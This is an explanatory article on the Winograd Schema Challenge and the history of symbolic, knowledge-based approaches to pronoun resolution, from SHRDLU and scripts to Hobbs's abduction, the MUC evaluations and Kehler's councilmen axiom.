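# Symbolic AI and the Winograd Schema Challenge: logic, hand-built knowledge and what learned knowledge changed

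## Winograd schemas and the symbolic approach to them

A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that differ in a word or two, where the difference changes which noun phrase a pronoun refers to. The name comes from an example that the computer scientist Terry Winograd published in 1972:

*The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared/advocated violence.*

In the sentence "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence", readers take "they" to mean the councilmen. If "feared" is changed to "advocated", readers take it to mean the demonstrators. People rarely notice the ambiguity, but for decades no program could resolve it reliably. In 2011 Hector Levesque, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, proposed a collection of such pairs as a test of machine understanding, the Winograd Schema Challenge. He thought the most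 likely way to pass it was symbolic AI, which stores knowledge as explicit symbols and statements and draws conclusions by applying rules to them. Researchers had worked on pronouns this way since the 1970s, and several groups took up Levesque's challenge in the 2010s. But systems built on language models, which are neural networks trained to predict text, passed it first. By 2019 they were answering 90% of the questions correctly, according to *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022).

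Grammar narrows the choice of referent in Winograd's example but does not settle it. "They" needs a plural referent, and both groups qualify. The two sentences also have the same structure, with a past-tense verb in the same place and "violence" as its object, so a procedure that uses only structure will pick the same group both times and be wrong once. Choosing correctly requires the difference between fearing and advocating, together with some facts about people that neither sentence mentions, which Kocijan and colleagues spell out. If one group fears that another will be violent, it has a reason to refuse that group a permit, whereas the applicants' own fear of violence would rarely be a reason to refuse them. Applicants who advocate violence also give the council a reason to refuse, but a council that advocated violence would have no such reason. Readers probably also draw on stereotypes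 about how councils and demonstrators regard violence.

The online catalogue *A Collection of Winograd Schemas* records an earlier wording from Winograd's 1970 doctoral thesis, in which the councilmen refuse the permit to a group of women. Winograd observed that anyone translating the sentence into French would have to know who "they" refers to, because French uses "ils" for the councilmen and "elles" for the women.

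### What a pair must satisfy

The standard illustration is a trophy and a suitcase. Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern, in *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, the 2012 paper that expanded Levesque's proposal, give it as "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big." Put "small" for "big" and the culprit changes from the trophy to the suitcase. The word that changes is the special word, and the noun phrases that the pronoun could refer to are the candidates. Kocijan and colleagues list six conditions for a proper schema:

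1. The two sentences are identical except for one or two words.
2. Both contain two noun phrases and a pronoun that could refer to either.
3. The natural reading of each sentence gives the pronoun a different referent.
4. Selectional restrictions, meaning limits on which nouns a word can sensibly go with, do not settle the answer.
5. Counting which words tend to occur together does not settle it either.
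6. Both sentences sound natural, and a reader understands them easily, ideally without noticing the ambiguity.

"The women stopped taking the pills because they were pregnant/carcinogenic" breaks the fourth condition. Pills cannot be pregnant and women cannot be carcinogenic, so a program can ignore the first half of the sentence and check which noun suits the adjective. "The racecar zoomed by the school bus because it was going so fast/slow" breaks the fifth. A school bus can also go fast, but "racecar" and "fast" appear together so often in text that counting word pairs gives a strong hint. Levesque and colleagues fixed this one by replacing the racecar with a delivery truck. They also suggest using randomly chosen first names, since "Joan" is no more closely associated with helping than "Susan" is.

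Schemas are also hard to write because they must have an easy, natural reading. If Frank is jealous when Bill says that "he" won the competition, "he" is plainly Bill. But no simple replacement for "jealous" makes "he" just as plainly Frank. "Pleased" fails because Frank might be pleased for Bill. To get a working pair, Levesque and colleagues had to make Bill a longtime rival and use "vindicated" and "crushed".

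Readers of English also have habits of interpreting pronouns that can override what they know about the world. Kocijan and colleagues, following the linguist Andrew Kehler, report that when the councilmen sentence is reworded to begin "The demonstrators were denied a permit by the city council", readers generally take "they feared violence" to be about the demonstrators, although this makes less sense. A schema writer has to find a pair of sentences in which these habits do not interfere with either one, and for many promising first sentences, writers never find a second.

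Some of the conditions are also hard to check. The line between a selectional restriction and a piece of common sense is blurry, and "occurs together" depends on which texts one counts. Several published schemas don't meet the conditions. In 2018 Paul Trichelair and colleagues used human annotators and found that 37 of the 273 sentences in a standard version of the collection (13.6%) can be solved by simple word associations. In one, a tree crashes through the roof of a house and the owner has to get "it" repaired, which suggests the roof because people repair roofs and seldom trees.

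### Why the test uses one sentence from each pair

The contestant sees only one of a schema's two sentences, which the examiner picks at random and turns into a question with two possible answers. A program that always picks the noun phrase nearest to the pronoun will answer "the suitcase" to both versions of the trophy sentence, which is right with "small" and wrong with "big". Its expected score is therefore 50% on this pair and on every other. Always picking the subject of the sentence does no better, and neither does any other rule that ignores the special word, because such a rule gives the same answer to both sentences and that answer is correct for only one of them.

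Davis (2015), in *What can go wrong with the Winograd Schema Challenge*, calls the paired format a crutch for the person writing the test, who can be fairly sure that the easy techniques are worthless, while the contestant faces only a series of hard pronouns. The pairing gives this assurance for techniques based on structure and word order, but not for tricks that use the special word, such as matching "fast" to "racecar". Excluding those depends on how carefully the writer applies the fourth and fifth conditions.

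Levesque and colleagues thought 50 questions would be enough to rule out guessing, and a program that guesses at random has about two chances in a billion of getting 45 or more of them right. Small advantages over chance are harder to establish. Trichelair and colleagues calculated that if ten programs guess at random on the published collection, the best of them will score above 55% more than a third of the time. This matters for the symbolic systems because several have reported scores in the fifties.

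### Levesque's argument

Levesque offered the challenge as a replacement for the Turing Test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in a typed conversation. Levesque and colleagues objected that the Turing Test rewards deception. A machine has to invent a height and a family for itself, and the winners of the Loebner competition, a restricted version of the test, got by on jokes and evasions in place of answers. A two-way question about a trophy leaves no room for that, and nobody needs an expert judge to mark it. Their case for reading a high score as a sign of understanding comes down to two premises and a conclusion:

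- The right answer depends on background knowledge that the words of the sentence do not express.
- Statistics about words cannot supply that knowledge, so access to a very large body of text would not help much. Their word for this is "Google-proof".
- A program that does much better than guessing must therefore have the knowledge and be able to reason with it, which is to say that it has common sense.

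They support the first premise with the councilmen example. Nothing in the sentence states that officials worry about public order, yet everyone gets the answer, so people must be using something they already know. They support the second with pairs such as "Joan made sure to thank Susan for all the help she had given/received". People write "give" and "receive" in statistically similar contexts, yet swapping one for the other changes the answer. They are more careful about the conclusion. Its strongest form is that anything which answers such questions well is thinking in the full sense. Like Turing, they are ready to defend the weaker claim that it behaves in a way we would call thinking in a person.

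The argument depends mostly on the second premise, which is a claim about what statistics can do. Levesque and colleagues had rather simple statistics in mind. When they doubted that a schema was Google-proof, they compared the number of search results for different phrases, and they warned that those counts are notoriously unreliable. A method that found much subtler patterns in text could make the premise false even if all their search counts were right. Also, even if people use common sense to resolve the pronoun, it does not follow that a program must, as some early critics said. In February 2011 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter wrote to Ernest Davis, Levesque's co-author at New York University, that the challenge would attract clever engineers with brute-force techniques who would solve it "without solving the problem of understanding whatsoever". Kocijan and colleagues, Davis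 among them, later conceded that Hofstadter had been right.

When they proposed the challenge, Levesque and colleagues expected symbolic methods to do best. They traced the idea to John McCarthy, a founder of AI, who in 1959 had proposed writing knowledge down in a formal language and giving the machine procedures to reason with it. This approach, called knowledge representation, still faced "tremendous scientific hurdles", but they believed it "remains the most likely path to success". A system would need commonsense knowledge, the things that nearly every adult knows but seldom says, about objects, space, time, emotions, social life and much else. The test allowed any method, and they wrote that if statistics worked better, "so be it". Davis openly hoped the challenge would turn researchers away from learning from text and back to commonsense reasoning. He also said that if statistical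 techniques turned out to be enough for resolving pronouns, he would be ready to believe that they were enough for intelligence in general.

### The test sets and how people score on them

Davis wrote most of the collection in a month in the summer of 2010, at about three schemas an hour. Levesque had contributed the first eighteen, and the linguist Ray Jackendoff and others added more. The collection now holds 150 schemas. Its machine-readable version contains 285 single sentences and is called WSC285. Many researchers report results on only the first 273 sentences, called WSC273, for comparison with earlier work.

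Because schemas are so slow to write, the organizers of a contest held in 2016 also collected pronoun disambiguation problems (PDPs), which are passages, usually from published text, with an ambiguous pronoun and no twin sentence. The standard set has 122. *Planning, Executing, and Evaluating the Winograd Schema Challenge*, by Morgenstern, Davis and Ortiz, includes one adapted from *Little Women*, in which Mrs. March gives a mother tea and gruel while "she" dresses the baby as tenderly "as if it had been her own". The last phrase implies that "she" is not the baby's mother, so "she" must be Mrs. March. PDPs often need richer knowledge than schemas do, but they lack a twin that could expose a shortcut. Here, always picking the subject gives the right answer without any knowledge of babies, and there is no second sentence in which that rule would fail.

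People do not score 100% on either kind of problem. In 2015 David Bender had 403 online workers answer 40 schema questions each, and they chose the intended answer 92.1% of the time. For *Human tests of materials for the Winograd Schema Challenge 2016*, Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz (2016) recruited 21 people at New York University, two thirds of them not native speakers of English. They split the sentences of 89 unpublished schemas at random into two sets and gave each set to nine readers, who averaged 92% on one and 93% on the other. On 108 PDPs the average was 91%. Guessing would have averaged 44%, since some passages had as many as five candidates. The questions caused part of the shortfall, as fewer than half of the readers chose the intended answer on three of the 178 schema sentences.

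A 2018 paper on gender bias by Rachel Rudinger and colleagues reports in a footnote that people scored 86.5% on WSC273, but does not describe the method. This is well below the figure of about 92% for ordinary human performance in studies that do describe their methods, and below the 90% that Davis and colleagues set as the bar for "near human".

### What a symbolic system is

A symbolic system has a knowledge base, which is a store of statements, and an inference procedure, which draws conclusions from them. Some of the statements are facts about particular things ("the customer stabbed the teller"), and some are rules that hold for anything of a certain kind ("if X stabs Y, then Y is injured"). Statements that the system takes as true without deriving them are its axioms. Inference matches rules to facts and adds what follows, in this case that the teller is injured. Bennett (2022) explains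 in *Semantic Analysis of Winograd Schema No. 1* that, to resolve a schema, such a system needs both the sentence and the relevant background knowledge in logical form, and then applies its rules to them. One attraction is that the chain of steps also serves as an explanation of the answer.

People often call this tradition GOFAI, short for "good old-fashioned AI". The philosopher John Haugeland coined the label in his 1985 book *Artificial Intelligence: The Very Idea* for the view that thinking is manipulating symbols according to rules.

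In ordinary logic, a proved conclusion stands no matter what else one learns. This fits common sense badly, because common-sense rules have exceptions. For example, a stabbed person is injured unless he was wearing a protective vest, so a system that learns about the vest should withdraw the conclusion that he was injured. Researchers have devised several logics that allow this, and the one that appears most often in work on Winograd schemas is answer set programming (ASP). An ASP program is a list of facts and rules. Software called a solver finds the sets of statements that satisfy all the facts and rules and in which every statement is supported by a fact or rule.

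A schema from the collection shows how it works. A customer walks into a bank and stabs a teller, and "he" is immediately taken to the emergency room, or, in the twin sentence, to the police station. A tiny program for the first version could look like this:

```
stabbed(customer, teller).
injured(Y) :- stabbed(X, Y), not protected(Y).
taken(Y, emergency_room) :- injured(Y).
taken(X, police_station) :- stabbed(X, Y).
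1 { he(customer); he(teller) } 1.
:- he(X), not taken(X, emergency_room).
```

The first line is a fact. In the next three lines, `:-` means "if", so by the second line Y is injured if X stabbed Y and the program cannot conclude that Y was protected. The fifth line makes "he" exactly one of the two candidates. The last line rules out any solution in which the rules do not imply that "he" goes to the emergency room.

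The solver considers two candidates for "he", the teller and the customer. The program's rules imply that the teller goes to the emergency room and the customer to the police station. Choosing the customer therefore violates the last line, which leaves one answer set, in which "he" is the teller. Changing `emergency_room` to `police_station` in the last line alone makes the customer the answer. If the fact `protected(teller)` is instead added to the original program, the solver can no longer conclude that the teller is injured, so neither candidate satisfies the last line and the solver reports that there is no solution.

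People did the hard work before the solver started. They translated the English into the first and last lines and, already knowing the answer, wrote exactly the rules that lead to it. If the sentence had "hospital" in place of "emergency room", the program would find no answer, because it has no rule about hospitals. A system's coverage is the share of problems for which it has knowledge it can apply, and this program covers one schema.

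## Programs that resolved pronouns by reasoning, 1970 to 1995

The program for the bank sentence had only three rules and applied them to a single sentence. A program that must handle sentences its author never saw needs far more rules and a way to find the few that matter for a given pronoun. Between 1970 and 1995, researchers tried several ways of organizing such knowledge.

### SHRDLU and its table of blocks

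Terry Winograd built a program called SHRDLU at MIT for his doctoral thesis, and described it again in his 1972 book *Understanding Natural Language*. It ran a simulated robot arm over a simulated table with blocks, pyramids and a box, and a user could type orders and questions in English. At one point in Winograd's sample conversation the arm is already holding a block, and the user tells it to find a taller one "and put it into the box". Here "it" could mean the taller block or the one in the arm's grip. SHRDLU handled such a pronoun roughly like this:

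1. It gathered the noun phrases in the sentence and the earlier conversation as possible referents.
2. It dropped those of the wrong type for the pronoun's place in the sentence.
3. It rated the rest for plausibility, mostly by where they stood in the text.
4. If one stood out, it used that one. In this case it chose the taller block and printed a message telling the user so. If none stood out, it printed a question asking the user to choose.

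These steps require little knowledge of blocks, but SHRDLU needed such knowledge to find the object that a phrase described. It turned "a block which is taller than the one you are holding" into a small search procedure and ran it on a database that listed every object on the table with its size, color and position. The same database could settle some ambiguities of grammar. "Put the blue pyramid on the block in the box" could mean moving a pyramid that stands on a block into the box, or moving a pyramid onto a block that stands in the box. SHRDLU could check whether any blue pyramid was standing on a block, and it dropped the first reading if there was none.

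This worked because the database was complete. If it listed no pyramid on a block, there was none. Winograd used the councilmen sentence, which SHRDLU could not process, to show what happens outside such a world. A list of objects and positions does not include officials' reasons for refusing permits, and nobody could list those reasons and be sure the list was complete.

### Expectations, preferences and scripts

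Eugene Charniak, also at MIT, took up children's stories in his 1972 thesis. In one of them, Penny and Janet are shopping for Jack's birthday and Janet decides to get a kite. Penny objects that Jack has a kite and "will make you take it back". The most recently mentioned kite is the one Jack owns, but "it" is the one in the shop. Charniak's idea was to attach to each topic a set of small routines, called demons, which start to watch the story when the topic comes up and act when a particular kind of statement arrives. In outline, the kite story would go as follows:

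1. Janet's plan to give Jack a kite activates the demons for presents. One of them watches for a statement that the recipient already has such a thing.
2. "Jack has a kite" is such a statement. The demon adds the conclusion that Jack may not want the present, and with it the expectation that the present will go back to the shop.
3. "Take it back" matches the expectation. The object in the expectation is already the new kite, so "it" becomes the new kite.

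The program needs no separate procedure for the pronoun, because matching the sentence to the expectation identifies what the pronoun refers to. But somebody has to foresee each turn a story may take and write a demon for it, and as a long story goes on, more and more demons wait for statements that never come. Charniak also assumed that another program would translate the English into formal statements.

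Yorick Wilks, whose main paper on the subject appeared in 1975, wrote a program that translated English into French and so had to choose between "ils" and "elles" for "they", the difficulty Winograd had noticed. One of his examples is an instruction to give the bananas to the monkeys although "they" are not ripe, because "they" are very hungry. The French word for bananas is feminine and the word for monkeys is masculine. In Wilks's dictionary, each verb and adjective had preferences about the words used with it. The preference for "hungry" was an animal or a person, and for "ripe" it was something that grows on a plant. The program chose the reading that satisfied the most preferences. Reading the bananas as unripe and the monkeys as hungry satisfies two, and the reverse satisfies none. If both pronouns refer to the bananas, or both to the monkeys, one is satisfied. Wilks called these preferences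 rather than restrictions because the program could choose a reading that broke one, as when a car "drinks" petrol.

The banana sentence would fail Levesque's fourth condition, since selectional restrictions are enough to settle it. Many pronouns are harder, and Wilks gave the program some inference rules for them. If soldiers fire at a group of women and "several of them" fall, selectional restrictions don't settle who fell, because both soldiers and women can fall. But one rule says that a person under fire may be hit, and another that a person who is hit may fall, so a chain of two rules connects the women to the falling. Where several chains were possible, the program took the shortest, on the assumption that the writer meant whatever required the least inference.

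In *Scripts, Plans, Goals and Understanding* (1977), Roger Schank and the social psychologist Robert Abelson, both at Yale, stored knowledge in larger pieces. A script is a standard sequence of events with roles for the people in it. In the restaurant script, a customer enters, orders from a waiter, eats, tips, pays and leaves. Suppose a story reads: "John went to a restaurant. The waiter brought the steak. He left him a large tip." The word "restaurant" calls up the script, and John fills the role of customer. The last sentence matches the step in which the customer tips the waiter, so "he" is John and "him" is the waiter. The script also supplies an event the story omits, that John ate the steak.

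Scripts are little use when people do something unusual, as they mostly do in stories. Schank and Abelson therefore added plans and goals, which a program was meant to use to work out why a person might have acted as he did when no script applied. Resolving the pronoun in Winograd's sentence about the councilmen takes this kind of reasoning. A script for permit applications could include a step in which the council refuses, but both versions of the sentence match that step equally well.

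### Hobbs: a pronoun falls into place when the text makes sense

Charniak's demons and Schank and Abelson's scripts depend on recognizing a topic. The computational linguist Jerry Hobbs started instead from the connection between one sentence and the next. Hobbs (1979), in *Coherence and coreference*, defined a set of coherence relations, the ways one part of a text can bear on another, for instance by giving more detail or a cause. He defined each in terms of what an inference system could derive from the two parts. Often a pair of sentences would satisfy one of the definitions if two noun phrases referred to the same thing, and Hobbs proposed that the reader, or a program, then assumes that they do.

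His example is "John can open Bill's safe. He knows the combination." Hobbs's relation of elaboration holds when both sentences imply the same proposition and the second adds detail:

1. If John can open the safe, he knows of some action that will make it open.
2. If "he" knows the combination, he knows that dialing it will make the thing it belongs to open.
3. These are the same proposition, with the action filled in by the second sentence, provided that "he" is John and the combination belongs to Bill's safe.
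4. The system accepts both identities, and the text is coherent.

Step 3 settles more than the pronoun. The text has not mentioned a combination before, and the same match connects it to the safe.

Hobbs also gave another continuation, "He will have to get the combination changed soon," in which "he" is Bill. To work this out, a system has to know that people use safes to keep others out, that John's ability to open this one defeats its purpose, that a new combination would restore it, and that the owner is the person who would want that. Bennett, who discusses both versions, concludes that Hobbs's fairly simple relations will work in many cases but that coherence can also depend on much more complex knowledge. Bennett also notes that Hobbs reversed the common view that a text holds together because its sentences keep mentioning the same things. For Hobbs, speakers explain and elaborate in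 order to be understood, and mention the same things again as a result. Bennett believes the dependence runs in both directions.

Coherence can't fully explain how readers resolve pronouns, since the reading habits that interfere with some schemas also interfere here. In an example from Kocijan and colleagues, Barbara has two sons but Ann has no children, and the next sentence is "Her children are in elementary school." Readers take "her" to be Ann and are then confused by the contradiction. This doesn't happen when Ann is mentioned before Barbara.

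The theory also has a gap that matters more to a programmer, which is that nearly any reading is coherent with enough extra assumptions. Perhaps the "he" who knows the combination is Bill, and John can open the safe because Bill told him. The two sentences don't rule this out. This reading requires more assumptions, but the 1979 definitions did not measure how many.

### Abduction and its costs

In the following decade, Hobbs and his colleagues at SRI International, a research institute in California, supplied a measure for comparing explanations. They borrowed the idea of abduction, which is inference to the best explanation. Given the rule "if it rains, the lawn gets wet", deduction infers a wet lawn from rain, while abduction infers rain from a wet lawn. A sprinkler may have wet the lawn instead, so abduction needs a way to choose between explanations.

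In *Interpretation As Abduction*, Hobbs, Stickel and colleagues (1993) describe interpreting a text as finding the minimal explanation of why it would be true. Their system, TACITUS, translated a sentence into logic and tried to prove it from knowledge the speaker and hearer share. If it could not prove part of the sentence, it could assume that part, with a penalty. One example, from a report on ship's equipment, mentions that the crew disengaged a "compressor". To find out which one, TACITUS tried to prove that a compressor exists. Its knowledge base contained a particular starting-air compressor and a rule that starting-air compressors are compressors, so it could complete the proof and identify that object as the referent. The method is the same for a pronoun, but a pronoun provides hardly any description, so the system has to rely almost entirely on the rest of the sentence.

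Every statement in the logical form of the text has a cost, which the system adds to the interpretation's total if it assumes the statement outright. Every condition in a rule has a weight. To explain a statement by a rule, the system multiplies the statement's cost by each weight to get the costs of assuming the conditions instead. Anything the system can prove from its knowledge base adds nothing to the total. If the same assumption turns up twice, the system counts it once, at the lower cost. The system chooses the interpretation with the lowest total.

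The safe example shows how this picks a referent. Take a cost of 10 for each of three statements: John can open Bill's safe, "he" knows a combination, and the combination belongs to something. Take also one rule, with weights after the carets:

```
knows(P, C)^0.6  and  combination_of(C, S)^0.6   →   can_open(P, S)
```

Assuming all three statements without connecting them costs 30. If the system instead uses the rule to explain John's ability, it has to assume that John knows the combination (0.6 × 10 = 6) and that it is the combination of Bill's safe (another 6). If "he" is John, the second sentence repeats these two assumptions at no further cost, and the total is 12. If "he" is Bill, the statement that Bill knows the combination matches neither assumption and costs its full 10, for a total of 22.

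A second rule allows for the possibility that Bill told John. Under this rule, P knows C if someone told P and that person knows C, and each condition again has a weight of 0.6. The assumption that John knows the combination, which cost 6, is then replaced by two assumptions that cost 3.6 each. One of them is that Bill knows the combination, which the second sentence also requires.

| Assumption | "He" is John | "He" is Bill | "He" is Bill, who told John |
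|---|---|---|---|
| John knows the combination | 6 | 6 | explained |
| It is the combination of Bill's safe | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Bill knows the combination | – | 10 | 3.6 |
| Bill told John the combination | – | – | 3.6 |
| Total | 12 | 22 | 13.2 |

The system correctly chooses John. The weights in the rule add up to 1.2, so assuming an explanation costs slightly more than assuming the fact it explains, and the system looks for causes only when another part of the text offsets some of that cost. But the margin over the third reading is narrow. If the weights in the rule about telling were 0.45, that reading would cost 11.4 and the system would answer Bill. Hobbs and colleagues set their weights by hand, from a rough sense of how much each condition contributes to the conclusion. In 1990 Charniak and Solomon Shimony showed that costs can be treated as negative logarithms of probabilities, which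 makes the lowest-cost explanation the most probable one. This gave the costs a meaning, but someone still had to supply the probabilities.

Abduction also handles exceptions well. A rule can include an extra condition that stands for everything its author left out. In the rule that a stabbed person is injured, for example, this condition covers the absence of a protective vest. The system can never prove the condition, but it can assume it with a penalty. Hobbs and colleagues applied abduction to a sentence similar to Winograd's, in which the police prohibit some women from demonstrating and "they" fear violence. Kehler and colleagues later analyzed Winograd's original sentence about the councilmen in a similar way.

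### How the researchers judged their own work

Almost all of this work was proof of concept. A researcher chose a few sentences, wrote down the knowledge needed to resolve their pronouns, and showed that the program or formal derivation reached the right answer. This establishes that the methods can express the reasoning, but for most of these systems nobody knows how often they would succeed on text that someone else chose.

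In 1978 Hobbs published a test of a method he called naive, which used no knowledge of the world. It searched the grammatical structure of the current and earlier sentences in a fixed order and took the first noun phrase of the right gender and number. Hobbs applied it by hand to 300 pronouns from a history book, a novel and a news magazine. It was right 88% of the time, or 92% with simple selectional restrictions added. Only 132 of the pronouns had more than one plausible referent, and on those the method with restrictions was right 82% of the time. Hobbs did not think the naive method was the answer, but its score was hard for a reasoning program to beat.

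The best-known criticism from inside the field is *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, by the AI researcher Drew McDermott (1976), who wrote that AI had always been on the border of respectability, "and therefore on the border of crackpottery". He made fun of researchers who name a routine UNDERSTAND and then credit it with understanding. He also described a researcher who builds version I of a program, lists its shortcomings, and writes as though version II, which would fix them, already existed. Others then avoid the problem because it looks solved. McDermott admitted to the same faults, and Paine (2009), in a blog post that borrows his title, thought that researchers still had them 33 years later. McDermott complained mainly about how people described their programs, and less about the lack of tests on unseen text. But an independent test would have exposed both faults, because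 version II did not exist to be tested.

### The evaluations of the 1990s

Such tests began with the Message Understanding Conferences (MUC), first held in 1987. For the third, in 1991, fifteen groups entered systems that had to read news reports about terrorism in Latin America and fill in forms stating who attacked whom, where, when, and with what effect. The organizers supplied 1,500 sample reports with the correct forms and a scoring program, then tested the systems on 100 new reports. They measured recall, the share of the right answers that a system found, and precision, the share of its answers that were right.

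SRI entered TACITUS, and Appelt, Hobbs and colleagues (1993) reported in *FASTUS* that it achieved 24% recall and 40% precision on the task. Sentences of 60 to 100 words were fairly common in the reports. TACITUS parsed them slowly and often wrongly, and the errors spoiled the reasoning that followed. It also ran its computationally intensive search for explanations on every sentence that passed a filter, although only about a tenth of the text was relevant. The filter had to be loose to avoid losing relevant sentences, so it also let through many irrelevant ones.

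Hobbs, Appelt and colleagues report in a later paper, also called *FASTUS*, that TACITUS had the highest precision of any system in 1991 but needed 36 hours to process 100 messages. They found this "simply too embarrassing" to report. They also blamed the slowness for the system's poor recall, because it slowed development. Testing how a new rule changed the score took a day and a half.

For the next conference, in 1992, the same group replaced TACITUS with FASTUS, which picked out simple phrases and matched them against 95 patterns, such as "killing of" followed by a person. It did no reasoning about the world. The group prepared it for the terrorism reports in three and a half weeks. It processed 100 messages in under 12 minutes and reached 44% recall and 55% precision, among the best results of the evaluation.

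The system's treatment of pronouns was crude. It looked for a referent only when the pronoun stood for a possible victim. It searched the earlier noun phrases of the same sentence from left to right, at most four phrases back, then the previous sentences in the same way, most recent first, until it reached a paragraph break. It chose the first noun phrase that could be a human victim and agreed in number. This rule was right in every relevant case in the first 200 development messages. Then Appelt and colleagues tried it on a report that cited "the police" and a driver as sources for the statement that the attorney general was traveling with two bodyguards. The next sentence was "One of them was injured." The rule reached the police first and chose them as the referent. A reader knows that the police are mentioned as a source, and that bodyguards beside a man under attack are likely to get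 hurt.

The evaluations showed that a system without much of the knowledge that readers use could do better than a reasoning system on a useful task, and that its builders could improve it week by week while the builders of the reasoning system waited for output. This result did not refute abduction as an account of how people interpret texts. Appelt and colleagues distinguished extracting information, where most of the text and the finer shades of meaning do not matter, from understanding a text, where they do. They also called grammatical ambiguity "AI-complete", meaning that no program will parse English reliably until people have encoded much of the knowledge that readers use.

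People wrote the patterns in FASTUS, so it was no more statistical than TACITUS. The statistical methods grew out of the way the conferences scored programs, which used thousands of texts with correct answers attached. Programs could also learn from these texts. The sixth conference, in 1995, added a task in which systems had to link all the expressions in a text that refer to the same thing. In 2001 Wee Meng Soon, Hwee Tou Ng and Daniel Lim trained a program on the conference texts with twelve simple features, including the distance between two expressions and whether they agreed in number and gender. It did about as well as the better hand-built systems without any hand-written axioms.

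Such features settle a large share of the pronouns in ordinary news text, as Hobbs's 1978 count would suggest, and an average over all pronouns hides the few that require knowledge to resolve. Groups competing on the average had little reason to work on those few. Hobbs's idea continued mainly in linguistics, where Kehler (1995) argued in a Harvard thesis that theories of pronouns and ellipsis must take account of the coherence relation between clauses. By then Kehler was also working on FASTUS, and co-wrote SRI's report on its entry to the 1995 conference with eight others.

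## One schema written out in logic: the councilmen and the demonstrators

In 2008 Kehler, Laura Kertz, Hannah Rohde and Jeffrey Elman tried to state the knowledge behind Winograd's councilmen sentence in a single axiom, which they admitted was a bit oversimplified. The axiom is short enough to test piece by piece, as Bennett did in a paper on the sentence that he presented in 2021. Although Winograd had published the sentence in 1972, Bennett knew of no analysis more detailed than the 2008 one.

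### One axiom for both sentences

With its conclusion written first, the axiom is:

```
Refuse(x, y, z)  ⇜  Fear(x, v) ∧ Advocate(y, v) ∧ Enable_to_cause(z, y, v)
```

The lowercase letters are variables, ∧ means "and", and the arrow means "plausibly follows from", which is weaker than strict implication. In words, if x fears v, y advocates v, and having z would enable y to cause v, then x would plausibly refuse to give z to y.

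To apply the axiom to a sentence, a system has to know how the two clauses are related, and here "because" supplies the relation. Kehler and Rohde (2013), in *A Probabilistic Reconciliation of Coherence-Driven and Centering-Driven Theories of Pronoun Interpretation*, treat the word as a sign of Explanation, the coherence relation in which the second clause gives a cause or reason for the first. In the theory they take over from Hobbs, a pronoun is a variable without a value, and it gets one while the reader works out the relation. So in a sentence of the form "P because Q", P should match the conclusion of some axiom and Q should match one of its conditions:

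1. "The councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit" matches the conclusion if x is the councilmen, y the demonstrators and z the permit.
2. With these values, the conditions become Fear(councilmen, v), Advocate(demonstrators, v) and Enable_to_cause(permit, demonstrators, v).
3. "They feared violence" matches the condition about fear if v is violence and "they" are the councilmen. "They advocated violence" matches the condition about advocating if "they" are the demonstrators.
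4. The system assumes the remaining conditions, as in abduction. For the "feared" sentence, it assumes that the demonstrators advocate violence and that the permit would enable them to cause it.

The incorrect readings fail at step 3. Step 1 identified the councilmen as the ones who refuse, and the axiom has no condition for fear felt by the people they refuse. One axiom therefore gives the right answer for both sentences, and the special word affects the answer only by determining which condition the second clause matches.

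Some evidence suggests that people's reading of pronouns does depend on the relation between clauses. Kertz, Kehler and Elman (2006), in *Grammatical and Coherence-Based Factors in Pronoun Interpretation*, gave 32 students short passages in which Samuel threatens Justin with a knife and something else happens. If "he" then blindfolds Erin, the clauses describe parallel actions. If "he" alerts security, the second action results from the first. The students took a pronoun in subject position to refer to the subject of the first clause 98% of the time in the parallel passages, and to the object 95% of the time in the result passages. They chose the subject 52% of the time overall, so a general preference for subjects would not explain their answers. But the result passages were written so that the events themselves pointed to one person. The experiment shows that knowledge about events can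 outweigh grammatical position, but it does not show whether readers store that knowledge as anything like an axiom.

Grammar does matter in other cases. Kehler and Rohde note that when readers learn that the press followed "him" to the next state, most take "him" to be Mitt after "Mitt narrowly defeated Rick" but Rick after "Rick was narrowly defeated by Mitt". The two sentences state the same fact and have the same logical form. Kehler and Rohde therefore combine two probabilities. The first is the probability that the writer will mention a given person next, which depends on the coherence relation. The second is the probability that the writer would use a pronoun for that person, which is higher for the topic of the previous clause. The axiom about permits bears only on the first, which may be why its answer differs from that of most readers when the sentence is reworded so that the demonstrators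 "were denied a permit by the city council".

### Many reasons to refuse

Bennett considers the axiom a reasonable but coarse statement of a general principle. It needs refining, and nobody could write down every such principle, but he considers neither objection decisive. He thinks the critical problem is choosing which principle to apply. There are countless reasons to refuse someone something, so a knowledge base covering many schemas would contain many rules ending in "refuse", and the words of the sentence may not indicate which one applies. Three of his variants show different ways this choice can go wrong.

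Suppose the councilmen refuse the demonstrators a permit because they fear that pickpockets will prey on the crowd. The axiom still correctly resolves "they" to the councilmen, since the party that refuses is again the one that fears. But step 4 adds the assumption that the demonstrators advocate pickpocketing. A system that kept the assumptions it made while reading would store this false belief along with the right answer.

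The axiom doesn't apply to "The councilmen gave the racketeers a permit because they feared blackmail," because nobody refuses anything. The system needs another rule, perhaps that people may give someone what he wants if they fear he will harm them. The two rules apply in similar circumstances but lead to opposite actions.

The most damaging variant has psychologists who refuse their patients a certificate of mental health "because they feared leaving their own house". The refusal and the fear are in the same places as in Winograd's sentence, so the axiom makes the psychologists the fearful ones. A reader understands that the patients are, because the certificate would state that they are well and a fear of leaving home suggests they are not. A second rule could be that people refuse a certificate to someone who does not meet its conditions. But then both rules match the sentence and give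 different answers, and the system has to choose between them.

*Resolution of Difficult Pronouns Using the ROSS Method* (Hofford, 2014) deals with this choice by attaching probabilities to rules. It describes a working program that resolved four schemas, including the councilmen, with hand-written knowledge. The program's main rule for the "feared" sentence, that a person who expects a harmful event will not grant a request, is simpler than Kehler's axiom. It has no condition about what the other party advocates, so the pickpockets would not be a problem for it. For the "advocated" sentence, the program tries each candidate as the one who advocates violence and applies another rule, that anyone who hears such advocacy expects harm. If the demonstrators are the advocates, the councilmen hear them and expect harm, so under the main rule they refuse the permit. This connects the two clauses,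 so the program accepts the demonstrators.

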